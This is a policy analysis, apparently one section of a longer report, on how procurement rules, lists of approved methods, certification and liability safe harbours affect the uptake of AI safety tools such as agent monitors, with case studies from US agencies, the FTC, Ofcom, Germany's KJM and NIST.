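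California's approach could create demand for safety tools indirectly, because a vendor that has to explain how it prevents harm would have a reason to buy a filter or commission a test. But if officials accept a well-written policy as an explanation, writing one will be cheaper than doing either. Demand therefore depends on whether the final certifications require test results.

The order may also favour companies that already sell to the state. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order doesn't direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. A new supplier would have to get the certificate before its first sale, while an established one could wait until its next bid.

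### When a tender demands past government use

Public buyers often ask bidders for proof that another agency already uses their product. This is a sensible shortcut for an official who can't judge a monitor, because another agency has at least found the product usable. But if every agency does the same, no new product can get its first government customer. Firms that already have government customers gain another reference with each contract, which widens their lead over other firms.

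FedRAMP's older route created the same problem for approvals. A supplier needed an agency to sponsor it before it could be approved, but tenders that required existing approval kept it from winning over an agency that might sponsor it. Removing the need for a sponsor solves this, and a buyer can also solve it by changing the tender.

In July 2026, a senior technology official at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large hospital system, told staff in a memo that tender documents must not state or imply that a bidder needs existing FedRAMP certification. FedScoop's *VA won’t require existing FedRAMP certification for cloud contracts, memo reveals* reports that the winner must still meet federal security standards and get the VA's own authorisation, which could take 60 days, before its service goes live. The official's stated aim was "avoiding unnecessary delays" in buying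 critical systems (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

The VA has moved the security check to after the award, so only the winner pays for it. Under the old order, a contract with ten bidders could require ten expensive approvals. But the winner may fail the check, and the VA would then have to start again after losing several months. That risk seems worth taking for a monitor that the hospital can do without in the meantime, but less so for a system it needs immediately.

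The US defence department went further the same month. It suspended the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification and told officials to remove the two higher levels from open tenders. According to Mondaq's *CMMC Phase II Suspension Requires Reconsideration Of Such Requirements In Solicitations* (2026), firms that had not bid because they lacked the certificate might now be able to argue that the department had wrongly excluded them. But the suspension hurt companies that had paid for the certificate early, expecting an advantage, and they may be slower to invest in the next one.

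A less drastic option is to make approval cheaper for small firms. In a draft memo, FedRAMP's advisory committee, FSCAC, proposed ready-made compliance packages that would let small suppliers inherit security controls from large cloud companies. This would avoid a lot of repeated work, but it could make a small supplier dependent on a large one, which would be awkward for a toolmaker whose product is supposed to check the large company's AI.

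### Two specifications for one monitor

Even a buyer that accepts newcomers can exclude them by the way it describes what it wants. Suppose a hospital needs a monitor for an AI agent that books appointments and orders supplies. Its first draft of the tender might read:

> The supplier shall provide Product X, or a monitor with Certificate Y, already in use at two or more federal agencies.

A purchasing officer can check this in an afternoon and defend the choice easily if something goes wrong. But a better monitor that came out last month can't win, and nothing in the tender says what the hospital needs the monitor to do. An alternative draft might read:

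> The monitor shall stop at least 94% of forbidden actions in a test of 1,000, which the hospital will choose and keep secret. It shall wrongly stop no more than 1% of permitted actions. The supplier shall repeat the test after any major change.

Any supplier can now compete, whatever method its monitor uses. The hospital also finds out how well the product works on the kind of agent it uses, which neither a certificate nor a reference would show. However, the hospital now has to prepare 1,000 realistic forbidden actions, and it lacks staff who can do this.

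A smaller test would be cheaper but much less reliable. With only 100 forbidden actions and a pass mark of 95, a monitor that catches 95% in the long run would fail about 38% of the time by chance. In the larger test, with its pass mark of 94%, the same monitor would pass more than nine times out of ten, while one that catches only 90% would almost never pass. These figures assume that the test actions are independent. If many of them are variations on the same trick, the test gives the hospital less evidence than the same number of independent actions would.

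Most hospitals couldn't design such a test alone, but a central purchasing body could build one and share it. The body would have to keep replacing the test cases, because suppliers would learn them over time. The first specification remains reasonable where no good test exists, as with audits and red-team exercises, or where the purchase is too small to justify one.

### Open and pre-specified research contracts

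A US Air Force programme provides some of the best evidence on what happens when a public buyer stops specifying the product. It gives small firms research contracts, which can lead to much larger ones. Traditionally, the Air Force asked for something narrow, such as a way to measure the health of "High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 it kept these "Conventional" competitions but added "Open" ones, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

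*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. In both kinds of competition, three officials scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how many firms won. Firms just above and just below the cutoff are likely to be very similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

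Winning an Open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later defence contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points. This is a large effect, since only about one in six firms in the sample got such a contract. It also raised the chance of attracting venture capital by about 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, even though they were worth about $150,000 and Open awards only about $50,000. Conventional awards did seem to increase the chance of winning more awards from the same programme, though the evidence for this was weaker.

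Open competitions may have attracted better firms, which could explain part of the difference in outcomes, especially for venture capital, but probably not all of it. Their applicants were more likely to have venture capital already, for example. Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition and later to an Open one. Among these firms, winning an Open award still raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the Conventional programme, awards in the less narrowly defined competitions also led to more patents than the others did.

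The researchers urge some caution about the exact size of the effect on contracts because the estimate has a wide margin of error. Two of them had ties to the buyer, as Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell had an unpaid government position for the research. The researchers counted a later contract with the same firm as technology adoption, though that contract may be for a different technology. They didn't measure whether the military's equipment got better.

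The comparison with AI safety tools holds only in part. The Air Force was awarding small research contracts, so it could fund many Open proposals and accept that some would lead nowhere, while a hospital needs only one finished monitor and has less room for failure. But Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the researchers' own summary, suggests that open calls suit modular technologies with low barriers to entry and a strong civilian market. Filters and monitors fit that description fairly well.

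Officials reviewed Open and Conventional proposals in the same way, and the difference lay in what firms could propose, so the study is not evidence for weaker vetting. A government that wants new safety tools could likewise keep a demanding test without specifying what the product must be.

### How AI gets in without a tender

Strict lists and careful tenders affect only the purchases that go through them. In 2019, GAO found that 15 of 24 large federal agencies were using some cloud services that FedRAMP hadn't authorised, although government policy required them to use the programme. One agency reported using 90 such services. The finding predates the current wave of AI, but it shows that agencies will bypass a list even when it is compulsory.

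Local governments have more ways around formal purchasing. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). They found that cities could acquire AI without a competitive tender, for instance through purchases too small to require one, free tools, or new features in software they already had. Interviews with so few people can't show how much AI comes in by each route. New features in existing software are particularly hard to catch, because nobody decides to buy them.

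AI systems get through purchasing rules more easily than the tools that check them do. A large software company can add an AI agent to the office software a hospital already uses, and staff may start using it the same day. An independent monitor for that agent usually comes from a new supplier, which needs a contract, a security review and perhaps a reference from another agency. A strict purchasing list could therefore delay the monitor by a year without delaying the agent.

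## Lists of approved methods in online safety law

Online safety law is ahead of AI law in approving individual tools. Regulators in the United States, Britain and Germany have all had to decide whether websites may rely on software that estimates a person's age from a picture of their face, and each uses a different kind of list. This software uses AI to protect people online, whereas an agent monitor protects people from an AI system. But both have error rates that have to be measured, and users try to get past both.

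### The FTC's list and its petition route

In the United States, the COPPA rule on children's privacy requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal data. The rule lists acceptable ways to get consent, such as a signed form or a card payment.

According to the FTC, which enforces the rule, a company may use a method that isn't on the list if it is reasonably designed, given the available technology, to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent. The company doesn't need approval, but some companies want to know in advance that their method will be accepted.

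Since July 2013, companies have been able to apply to add a new method to the FTC's list of approved ways to obtain parental consent. According to Mondaq's *FTC Provides Guidance On Obtaining Parental Consent Under COPPA*, the applicant must describe the method in detail and analyse how it meets the standard. The FTC then asks for public comments and must decide within 120 days of the filing. It assesses the general method rather than one firm's version of it, and any company can use an approved method. This helps good methods spread but gives companies less reason to apply, because the applicant pays for evidence that also benefits its rivals.

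Few companies have applied. The FTC appears to have decided seven applications between 2013 and 2024. It approved two methods: asking parents questions that a child probably could not answer (2013), and matching a parent's face to a photo ID (2015). It refused four applications, and closed another because existing methods already covered it.

The company AgeCheq accounted for two of the refusals. The FTC rejected its first application because the proposed method relied on a financial transaction and a signed form, which the rule already recognised. AgeCheq could still sell its product, but without the FTC's endorsement.

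Another company, AssertID, wanted to verify parents through their contacts on social networks. Ifrah Law's *FTC Vigilant on Children's Privacy* reports that the FTC doubted this would work, partly because many profiles were fake, and that it called for more research, development and use. AssertID's customers could legally use the method and so provide the evidence the FTC asked for, but few companies would want to rely on a method the regulator had just called unproven.

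The most recent refusal concerned facial age estimation. In June 2023, ESRB, Yoti and SuperAwesome's *Application for Approval of a Verifiable Parental Consent Method* (2023) asked the FTC to accept software that analyses a person's face to confirm that they are an adult. ESRB rates video games, and Yoti sells age checks.

Yoti had also submitted its software for testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The applicants asked the FTC for a 90-day delay because the results were due soon. On 29 March 2024, almost ten months after the application, the FTC voted 4–0 to refuse it. The FTC had received more than 350 comments and took no position on whether the method was good enough. GameSpot's *FTC Temporarily Denies ESRB Application For Face Scan Tech* reports that the FTC told the applicants to apply again once the NIST results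 were out.

NIST published its report in May, within the 90 days the applicants had asked for. The report might not have won them approval, because NIST found that performance varied widely among the six algorithms it tested and that all of them could be improved. But the FTC could have decided on the merits that summer. Instead, the applicants would have had to start again with a method that the FTC had neither accepted nor faulted.

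When the FTC revised the rule in 2025, it wrote the two approved methods into the text and added one that uses text messages. It didn't add facial age estimation, but in February 2026 it made the technology easier to use for a different purpose, finding out a user's age. Wiley Rein's *FTC Announces COPPA Policy Enforcement Statement, Forthcoming Rule Review* (2026) explains that general and mixed-audience sites can now collect data for this without first getting a parent's consent, if they meet certain conditions. Sites aimed mainly at children can't use this exemption.

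To qualify for the FTC's COPPA exception for age verification data, a site must, among other conditions, take reasonable steps to check that its method is likely to give "reasonably accurate results", according to Biometric Update's *FTC makes COPPA exception for data collected for age verification process*. The FTC has therefore set a criterion for age checks, while keeping a list of approved methods for parental consent. It also plans to review how the rule treats age verification.

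There seem to be no published figures on how many services use each consent method, but there are signs that the methods put families off. The privacy think tank FPF, whose supporters include technology companies, found that many parents don't complete the process (FPF, 2023). Their children may then lie about their age or move to general services with weaker protection, and some developers have stopped making products for children. FPF suggests replacing the list with criteria, which could allow easier methods, but parents would still have to prove who they are.

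### Ofcom's criteria for age checks

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, services that allow pornography or certain other harmful content must use "highly effective" age checks. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online* (2025) explains that the communications regulator, Ofcom, started with criteria, requiring a method to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. Ofcom named seven methods that could meet this standard, including facial age estimation, photo-ID matching and credit card checks, and said the list was not exhaustive. It ruled out asking users to state their own age. The rules also cover some generative AI tools that produce pornography.

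A service doesn't need Ofcom's permission to start using a method, but it must be able to defend its choice. This got tools into use quickly. Ofcom published the guidance in January 2025, and services that allow pornography had to have age checks in place by July. Mondaq's *Ofcom Warns That Tougher Action Is Needed On Age Assurance* reports that a sample of 32 services carried out more than 69 million checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Britain's ten most popular pornography sites now all have checks. According to Ofcom, X, Telegram, Discord and Reddit have also introduced age controls.

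These figures measure how widely services use age checks, not how well the checks work. Among children asked to verify their age, the share who encountered a highly effective check rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026, so most still encountered a weaker one. Some large platforms relied on age inference, which guesses a user's age from their behaviour on the site. Ofcom now has "serious doubts" about some of these systems and thinks they may miss many children.

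Under open criteria, a weak tool can leave children poorly protected for months before the regulator objects. *Aylo's device-level age checks may not meet 'highly-effective' bar* (Burt, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Ofcom was investigating whether Pornhub's use of checks on users' devices met the standard. Ofcom's system allowed Pornhub to try the checks first, at the risk of a later penalty, whereas a system of prior approval would have made it wait for an answer before relying on them.

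Toolmakers also complain that they don't know how accurate their tools must be. Biometric Update's *UK tech secretary asks Ofcom to clarify what 'highly effective age assurance'* describes a long-standing industry request for a numerical threshold. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, has suggested that a system should stop more than 95% of under-18s and more than 99% of under-16s from seeing the most harmful content. With a threshold like this, a small company could use a test result to show that its tool is accurate enough, though the threshold's usefulness would depend on how realistic the test was.

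In June 2026, the government announced a ban on social media for under-16s and asked Ofcom what a highly effective check at that age would involve. Ofcom replied in October with *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), which identifies four suitable methods. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom To Issue Guidance On How Age Checks At 16 Can Support* (2026) lists them as photo-ID matching, banking information, digital identity services and facial age estimation.

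The other three methods on the original list work only for adults. People in Britain must be 18 to have a credit card, for example, so a card can't show that somebody is 16. Ofcom also rejected parental consent, which is the purpose of the whole American list. One reason was that too many parents would help their children get round the ban. A regulator's approval of a method therefore means little unless the regulator states what the method is for.

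The shorter list could also exclude people who are old enough, because all four methods either require photo ID or are likely to need it as a fallback. Biometric Update's *Ofcom identifies 4 age assurance methods as highly-effective for 16 year-olds* reports that around 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence.

### Accreditation for tools that detect illegal content

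The same Act requires much more preparation before Ofcom can order a service to use software that detects terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. The government must first approve minimum standards of accuracy, and then Ofcom or a body it appoints must accredit the tool as meeting them. Orders to detect child sexual abuse material can also cover private messages.

The first of these steps took almost three years. Ofcom consulted on the standards in December 2024 and received more than 800 responses, 782 of them linked to a campaign by the Open Rights Group, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its annual report*. Ofcom gave its advice in May 2026, and on 4 September the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.

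Ofcom appears not to have accredited any tools by late November. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimated that setting up the scheme would take 6 to 14 months and accrediting a tool another 4 to 9. If set-up began when the standards came out, the first tool would pass between July 2027 and August 2028, though it could be sooner if Ofcom had already done some of the work. PUBLIC expected about 40 to 80 applicants in each accreditation period, but companies it interviewed said they would apply only if accreditation helped them sell their tools.

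Under the standards in Ofcom's May draft, *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), an assessor grades the developer's evidence on technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. The standards don't set a minimum accuracy rate. Each answer gets 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and otherwise 0. The assessor then converts the points into scores out of 100.

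A tool needs at least 80 for the part on performance metrics, 40 for every other part and 60 under each of the four headings. It also needs an overall score of 60, but any tool that reaches 60 under every heading will meet this requirement, because the overall score is a weighted average of the heading scores.

The developer must report how often the tool flags innocent content, but the draft sets no maximum. That rate matters a lot when illegal content is rare. Suppose a service carries 100 million messages a day, of which 100 are illegal. A tool that catches 90% of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would find 90 illegal messages and flag about 100,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Ofcom could take this into account when deciding whether to order a service to use the tool. The draft also states that accreditation isn't an endorsement.

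Ofcom could also have required independent tests, but decided against making them mandatory, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). PUBLIC had estimated that a scheme with its own tests would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million in the first year, about five times as much as one based on audits alone. The tests would also require a secure collection of illegal material, which very few organisations can lawfully hold. Without independent tests, however, an assessor has to rely largely on evidence the developer chooses to submit.

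In November 2026, Ofcom announced wider duties on services to match uploads against known abuse images and, in some cases, to use automated tools to find new ones. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that these duties could take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves, probably before Ofcom has accredited any tools. Ofcom also plans to consult on naming specific technologies that certain services must use, a move towards more prescriptive rules for detection.

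### Germany's voluntary assessments

In Germany, websites may show pornography and some other harmful content only to "closed user groups" of adults. A company that sells age checks can ask the Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM) to assess its product, and the KJM publishes a list of the products it rates positively. Using a listed product helps a website show that it has met its duty, but the website remains responsible for other safeguards, such as ending inactive sessions.

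The German list has grown much faster than the American one. The KJM had positively rated 49 systems or components by March 2020 and 71 by April 2021, and it added two more in January 2026. Published figures on how long an assessment takes or how many applicants fail are hard to find.

But the KJM rates individual products, whereas the FTC approves types of method that anyone can use. Many of the German products work in similar ways, such as checking an identity document by video or using the electronic function of a German ID card. The German list would be much shorter if it counted types of method instead of products.

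The KJM also assesses components, which is useful because a small company can get approval for software that checks identity documents, and a website can combine it with another company's login system. The KJM first approved components in 2005 (Palzer, *KJM Evaluates Partial Solutions for Age Verification Systems as Positive*, 2005). A similar arrangement might suit AI safety tools, since a company that makes a good detector for one kind of attack may not be able to build a complete monitoring system.

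The KJM has also accepted new methods under criteria written for older ones. Its rules generally require personal contact when a website first identifies a user, which originally meant checking their ID face to face. The KJM later accepted live video calls, and in 2020 it approved two systems that automatically compare a user's face with their ID. *KJM approves AI-supported auto-identification age verification system* (Meese, 2026) describes a more recent example, which its maker says takes no more than two minutes.

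Facial age estimation was a bigger departure because it doesn't identify the user. The KJM accepted Yoti's version in 2021 with a five-year buffer, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti Facial Age Estimation receives regulator approval in Germany for online services*. The software must estimate a user's age as at least 23 before they can enter a service for over-18s.

A buffer makes it possible to approve a tool that often makes mistakes. Suppose an age-estimation tool's errors follow a bell curve and average three years in either direction. Without a buffer, it would let a 17-year-old into a service for adults about 40% of the time. A five-year buffer, which requires an estimated age of at least 23, cuts this to about 5%. But almost 80% of 20-year-olds would also fail and have to prove their age in another way.

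Yoti suggests a much smaller buffer for Britain's social media ban, with a threshold of 17 or 17.5 for an age limit of 16. With a threshold of 17, the software's average error would have to be about a third as large to stop 15-year-olds as reliably as the German buffer stops 17-year-olds. Yoti says almost all adults would pass easily, but it is harder to say how many 15-year-olds would also pass.

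A method can also become less reliable after it is added to the list. Hunter, Steinebach and Yannikos warn that new and simpler ways of fooling video identification now threaten its reliability. The KJM couldn't have considered these techniques in its early approvals because they didn't exist yet.

A long list also doesn't mean that websites use the tools on it. According to figures published by Landtag NRW, the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, 47% of Germans aged 11 to 17 have seen pornography, up from 35% in 2023. This doesn't mean the approved tools failed, because even good tools have no effect on sites that don't check ages. Some of the largest pornography sites are based abroad, and German regulators have spent years trying to make them check ages.

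### What the three countries can show

Facial age estimation offers the closest comparison, because all three regulators considered it and Yoti was involved in both the German and American cases.

| Country | Decision | What the method had to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Accepted in 2021 with a five-year buffer | The user is old enough |
| United States | Refused in March 2024 without a view on its merits | The person consenting is the child's parent |
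| Britain | Named in January 2025 as potentially highly effective | The user is not a child |

The FTC had a harder question to answer, so the American list was not necessarily too slow or worse than the other two designs. A perfect age estimate would show that the person giving consent was an adult, but not that they were the child's parent. A card payment doesn't prove that either, though, and it is already on the list. A new method may therefore have faced closer scrutiny than an old one with the same weakness.

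The timing differs too. Yoti's software may have improved between 2021 and 2025, and Ofcom could draw on NIST's first results by the time it published its guidance. Three decisions are far too few to separate the effect of the list from that of other factors.

Britain is a better comparison in one respect, because the same regulator handled age checks and detection tools under the same Act. Age checks were in wide use within two years of the Act, while the accreditation scheme appears to have approved no tools after three years. Some of this delay clearly came from having to set up the standards and the scheme first. But Parliament had good reason to be more careful about detection tools, since Ofcom could force a service to scan private messages with them. An adult who fails an age check can usually try another method, but someone whose private message the software wrongly flags may not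 have that option.

The methods websites use seem to depend more on enforcement than on the list. Ofcom has opened investigations into providers of 88 adult services and fined some of them. Even so, some sites without checks gained visitors after their competitors introduced them. A better list wouldn't have helped in Australia, which already has a minimum age for social media. Most children who still had accounts there said the platforms had never asked them for an age check, according to early evidence cited by Biometric Update.

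### NIST's public tests

NIST compares age-estimation software without approving any of it. Developers voluntarily submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same large collections of photographs. It then publishes the error rates and updates them as new versions arrive. NIST sets no pass mark, so a website that needs to keep out 13-year-olds can choose different software from one that needs to keep out 17-year-olds.

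The tests also show that the technology is changing quickly. In 2014, the most accurate algorithm estimated 67% of people's ages to within five years, with an average error of 4.3 years, according to NIST. In February 2026, the lowest average error for South Asian women was 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. The tests used different photographs, so the comparison is only approximate.

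Another test, "Challenge 25", lets people through only if the software estimates that they are at least 25. In May 2026, the best algorithm wrongly let through about 1.7% of those it should have stopped, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. A new company needs no sponsor or existing customer to appear in the same tables as an established one. Four developers submitted new algorithms for that update, one of them for the first time.

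Regulators can also use the results. The FTC wanted them before judging Yoti's method, and an American website could now cite them as evidence that its age check is reasonably accurate. The regulator or buyer still decides how much error to accept, since they know more about the harm a mistake would cause.

However, an error rate on stored photographs doesn't show how a complete product will perform. The photographs came partly from border, immigration and police agencies, and few people in them would have been trying to look older. A child at home might hold up a picture of a parent or ask an older brother to take the test. Buyers also can't tell from NIST's figures whether the version on sale is the one NIST tested.

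NIST could run these tests because American agencies already held millions of photographs of people whose ages they knew. Nobody has a comparable collection of examples of AI agents misbehaving, so a public test of agent monitors would be harder to set up.

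## The developer's choice between an approved method and an unproven one

A developer may stick with an approved safety method even when the law allows a better one. Suppose a company uses an approved monitor on its AI agents, and a newer, unapproved monitor seems to stop more harmful actions. If courts or regulators are more lenient with companies that use the approved monitor, the company would lose that advantage by switching. The same leniency can keep a poor method in use, because the company benefits whether or not the method prevents harm.

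### How much better the new method must be

A simple model shows the size of the problem. Let p_A be the probability that the company's system causes a serious accident over its lifetime if the company uses the approved method, and p_N the probability if it uses the new one. An accident costs the company L in compensation. If the company uses the approved method, a legal rule called a safe harbour reduces that compensation by a share s. Switching to the new method costs c.

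With the approved method, the company's expected cost is p_A(1 − s)L. With the new one, it is p_N × L + c. The company switches only if the second figure is lower, which means that:

p_N < p_A(1 − s) − c/L

Suppose p_A is 4%, L is $100 million, s is 0.5 and c is $0.5 million. The approved method then costs the company $2 million on average, and the company will switch only if the new method brings the risk below 1.5%.

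But the safe harbour shifts half the cost of an accident to the victims without reducing the total. The approved method's average cost to everyone combined is $4 million, and switching would reduce that total as long as the new method's risk was below 3.5%. If the new method's risk is 2.5%, switching lowers the total from $4 million to $3 million but raises the company's own cost from $2 million to $3 million, so the company keeps the approved method.

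The company may also be able to run the new monitor alongside the approved one and keep its safe harbour. Its expected cost is then half of the remaining harm plus the $0.5 million, so adding the new monitor saves money if the combined risk is below 3%. A list of approved methods therefore discourages companies from replacing an approved method more than from adding to it. A more generous safe harbour makes both replacing and adding harder to justify, and once it cuts liability by 87.5% or more, the company has no reason to do either.

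| Cut in liability (s) | Company replaces the old method if the new risk is below | Company adds the new method if the combined risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 75% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 90% | Never | Never |

With a 90% cut, the approved method leaves the company with an expected bill of $400,000, so the company wouldn't spend $500,000 on a new method even if that method removed the risk entirely.

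Adding a method may cost more than replacing one, because the company has to run both and handle false alarms from both. In the main example, adding remains the easier option until it costs two and a half times as much as replacing. Some methods can't be combined. Two monitors can watch the same agent, but two ways of training the same model may interfere with each other.

The model assumes that the company knows both risks, cares only about its average cost and would pay for all the harm if there were no safe harbour. It also assumes that an accident is equally costly under either method, that the methods cost the same to run, and that replacing the approved method forfeits the whole safe harbour. A company that fears losing customers after an accident has more reason to switch than the one in the model, because a safe harbour doesn't protect its reputation. But nobody knows a new method's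 risk precisely, and a manager who would take the blame for an unusual choice may want the new method to seem much safer before switching.

Removing the safe harbour wouldn't always solve the problem. Even without it, a small company that could pay at most $20 million before going bankrupt would switch only if the new method's risk was below 1.5%. Nobody appears to have estimated these quantities for AI developers, so the model is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

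### When a safe harbour does some good

The best argument for a safe harbour is that companies often don't pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose an unprotected system has a 6% risk of a $100 million accident, and an approved monitor costing $1.5 million would lower the risk to 4%. The monitor prevents $2 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs. But if victims can recover only half their losses, perhaps because the cause of an accident is hard to prove, the monitor saves the company only $1 million, so the company won't buy it. If a safe harbour halves the remaining liability of companies that use the monitor, the saving rises to $2 million, and the company buys it.

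The same rule could create demand for a useless monitor. If a certifier mistakenly approved one that left the risk at 6%, the safe harbour would still cut the company's expected bill from $3 million to $1.5 million. The company would therefore be willing to pay almost $1.5 million for the monitor, even if it knew the monitor was useless. In an ordinary market, customers stop buying a product once they learn that it doesn't work.

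Some makers of medical devices have had strong protection from lawsuits, because the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the strictest form of FDA approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device but not others. More and better new technologies appeared for the types with relaxed rules, especially from smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation. New firms also entered the market, and medical procedures that used the devices became cheaper.

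According to a summary of the research published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that campaigns for less regulation, deregulation can also improve product safety. One possible reason is that makers who no longer need the strictest approval also lose their protection from lawsuits, which gives them more reason to prevent injuries. But approval costs fell at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of liability. The FDA also knew these types of device well, so the results might be worse for AI safety tools that nobody has used for long. California's SB 813, under which the state would designate bodies to assess AI risks, has also raised the question of how much an approval should count in a lawsuit.

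### How courts favour common practice

Courts can favour older methods even without an official list of approved ones. When an injured person sues for negligence, a court may compare the defendant's conduct with what others in the same business normally do. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that this reliance on custom "taxes innovators and subsidizes replicators of conventional technologies". They find the same bias in cases about defective products and medical malpractice.

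Suppose courts would hold a company liable for 80% of its accidents if it used an unusual monitor, but only 40% if it used the one everybody else uses. If the company has a 4% risk of a $100 million accident, its expected liability is $3.2 million with the unusual monitor and $1.6 million with the common one, even if the two are equally good. The $1.6 million difference is the tax on innovation. In the model, following custom gives the company a safe harbour of 50%.

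But American courts don't always defer to custom. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) cites the 1932 case of *The T.J. Hooper*, in which Judge Learned Hand said that custom is "never" the measure of negligence. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though carrying a radio wasn't yet the general custom.

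After a ruling like that, a company can't count on common practice as a complete defence, and ignoring a clearly better method may itself be negligent. But Parchomovsky and Stein's argument holds as long as following custom improves a company's chances in court. Their essay analyses incentives, so it doesn't show how many useful inventions the law has held back. The effect on AI safety tools may be small for now, because few practices are settled enough to count as custom. An approved list could change that by giving courts a ready-made description of what a careful developer does.

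*Torts and Innovation* considers two remedies. One is to stop using custom as the benchmark. In the first example, the company would then switch whenever the new method's risk was below 3.5%. The other is to give innovations the same status as custom. With the same 50% safe harbour for the new method, the company would switch if that method's risk was below 3%.

The second remedy solves most of the problem, but somebody has to decide which new methods to protect, because protecting all of them would also reward methods that don't work. One way to decide is an equivalence clause, which accepts an unlisted method if it is shown to do at least as well as a listed one.

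### The cost of going first

Before a developer can choose an approved method, somebody has to take it through approval, and the first applicant may face a longer wait than later ones. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first medical device of its kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in regulatory approval than the devices that followed it. This implies that approval took about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. She roughly estimates the cost of such a delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

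Stern found that approval times for devices had little to do with how novel the technology was. Drugs show the opposite pattern from devices, with an advantage for early entrants. She notes in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* that drugs are a fairly uniform category that has been regulated for decades. AI safety tools seem closer to devices in this respect, since a reviewer who has spent a year on content filters has learned fairly little about how to judge an agent monitor.

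The delay also reduces the reward for being first. In an online discussion hosted by IGERT (2013), a US graduate research programme, Stern explained that the delay shortens the time a device maker has the market to itself. With the average delay she found, a maker that applied a year before its closest rival would reach the market only about five months earlier. The FTC's list of consent methods also weakens this reward, because it is open to an applicant's rivals.

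Most AI toolmakers can sell a product before it is approved, which makers of high-risk devices usually can't do. But their customers may still prefer to wait for approval, particularly if it comes with a safe harbour. A toolmaker with one product and little money could then run out of cash before its customers felt safe enough to buy.

### An argument about outdated methods

The fear that approval will leave developers using outdated AI safety methods came up in 2023, when the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, proposed that developers of advanced AI should have to get a licence and follow safety standards. In an online discussion of the plans, a critic writing as "gallabytes" asked how the group would make sure that such rules improved safety. The critic expected official rules to be at least six months out of date in a national emergency, and years or decades out of date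 otherwise. They warned that if approved safety techniques were as outdated as approved medical ones, regulation could greatly increase the risk of catastrophe.

Another commenter replied that regulators with the power to refuse large training runs were unlikely to use that power to ban safety techniques, and couldn't think of one that anyone might plausibly ban. The counterargument was that a licensing rule forbids everything above a certain scale until somebody approves it. A regulator could therefore delay a safety technique without deciding to ban it.

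The commenter who defended the plan also thought giving regulators a stop button was clearly worthwhile. The sceptical side accepted that a stop button would avoid the problem if regulators rarely used it. But they pointed out that a large project can take on only a limited amount of risk, so more legal risk leaves less room for the risk of new technology.

In the model, a developer who is free to use a method with a 2.5% risk still keeps one with a 4% risk, so the critic's worry doesn't depend on a ban. But a developer would often add the new method to the old one, so the critic is too pessimistic about the field being stuck with outdated techniques when the tools work well together. The estimated delay of years or decades was also a guess, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence for any particular length.

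### New York City's hiring audits

New York City provides evidence of the opposite problem, a weak method that counts as compliance. The city's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must tell applicants when they use such software, have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and publish a summary of the results.

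The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. Employers don't have to act on the results either, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

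Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The searches and the researchers' follow-up emails turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

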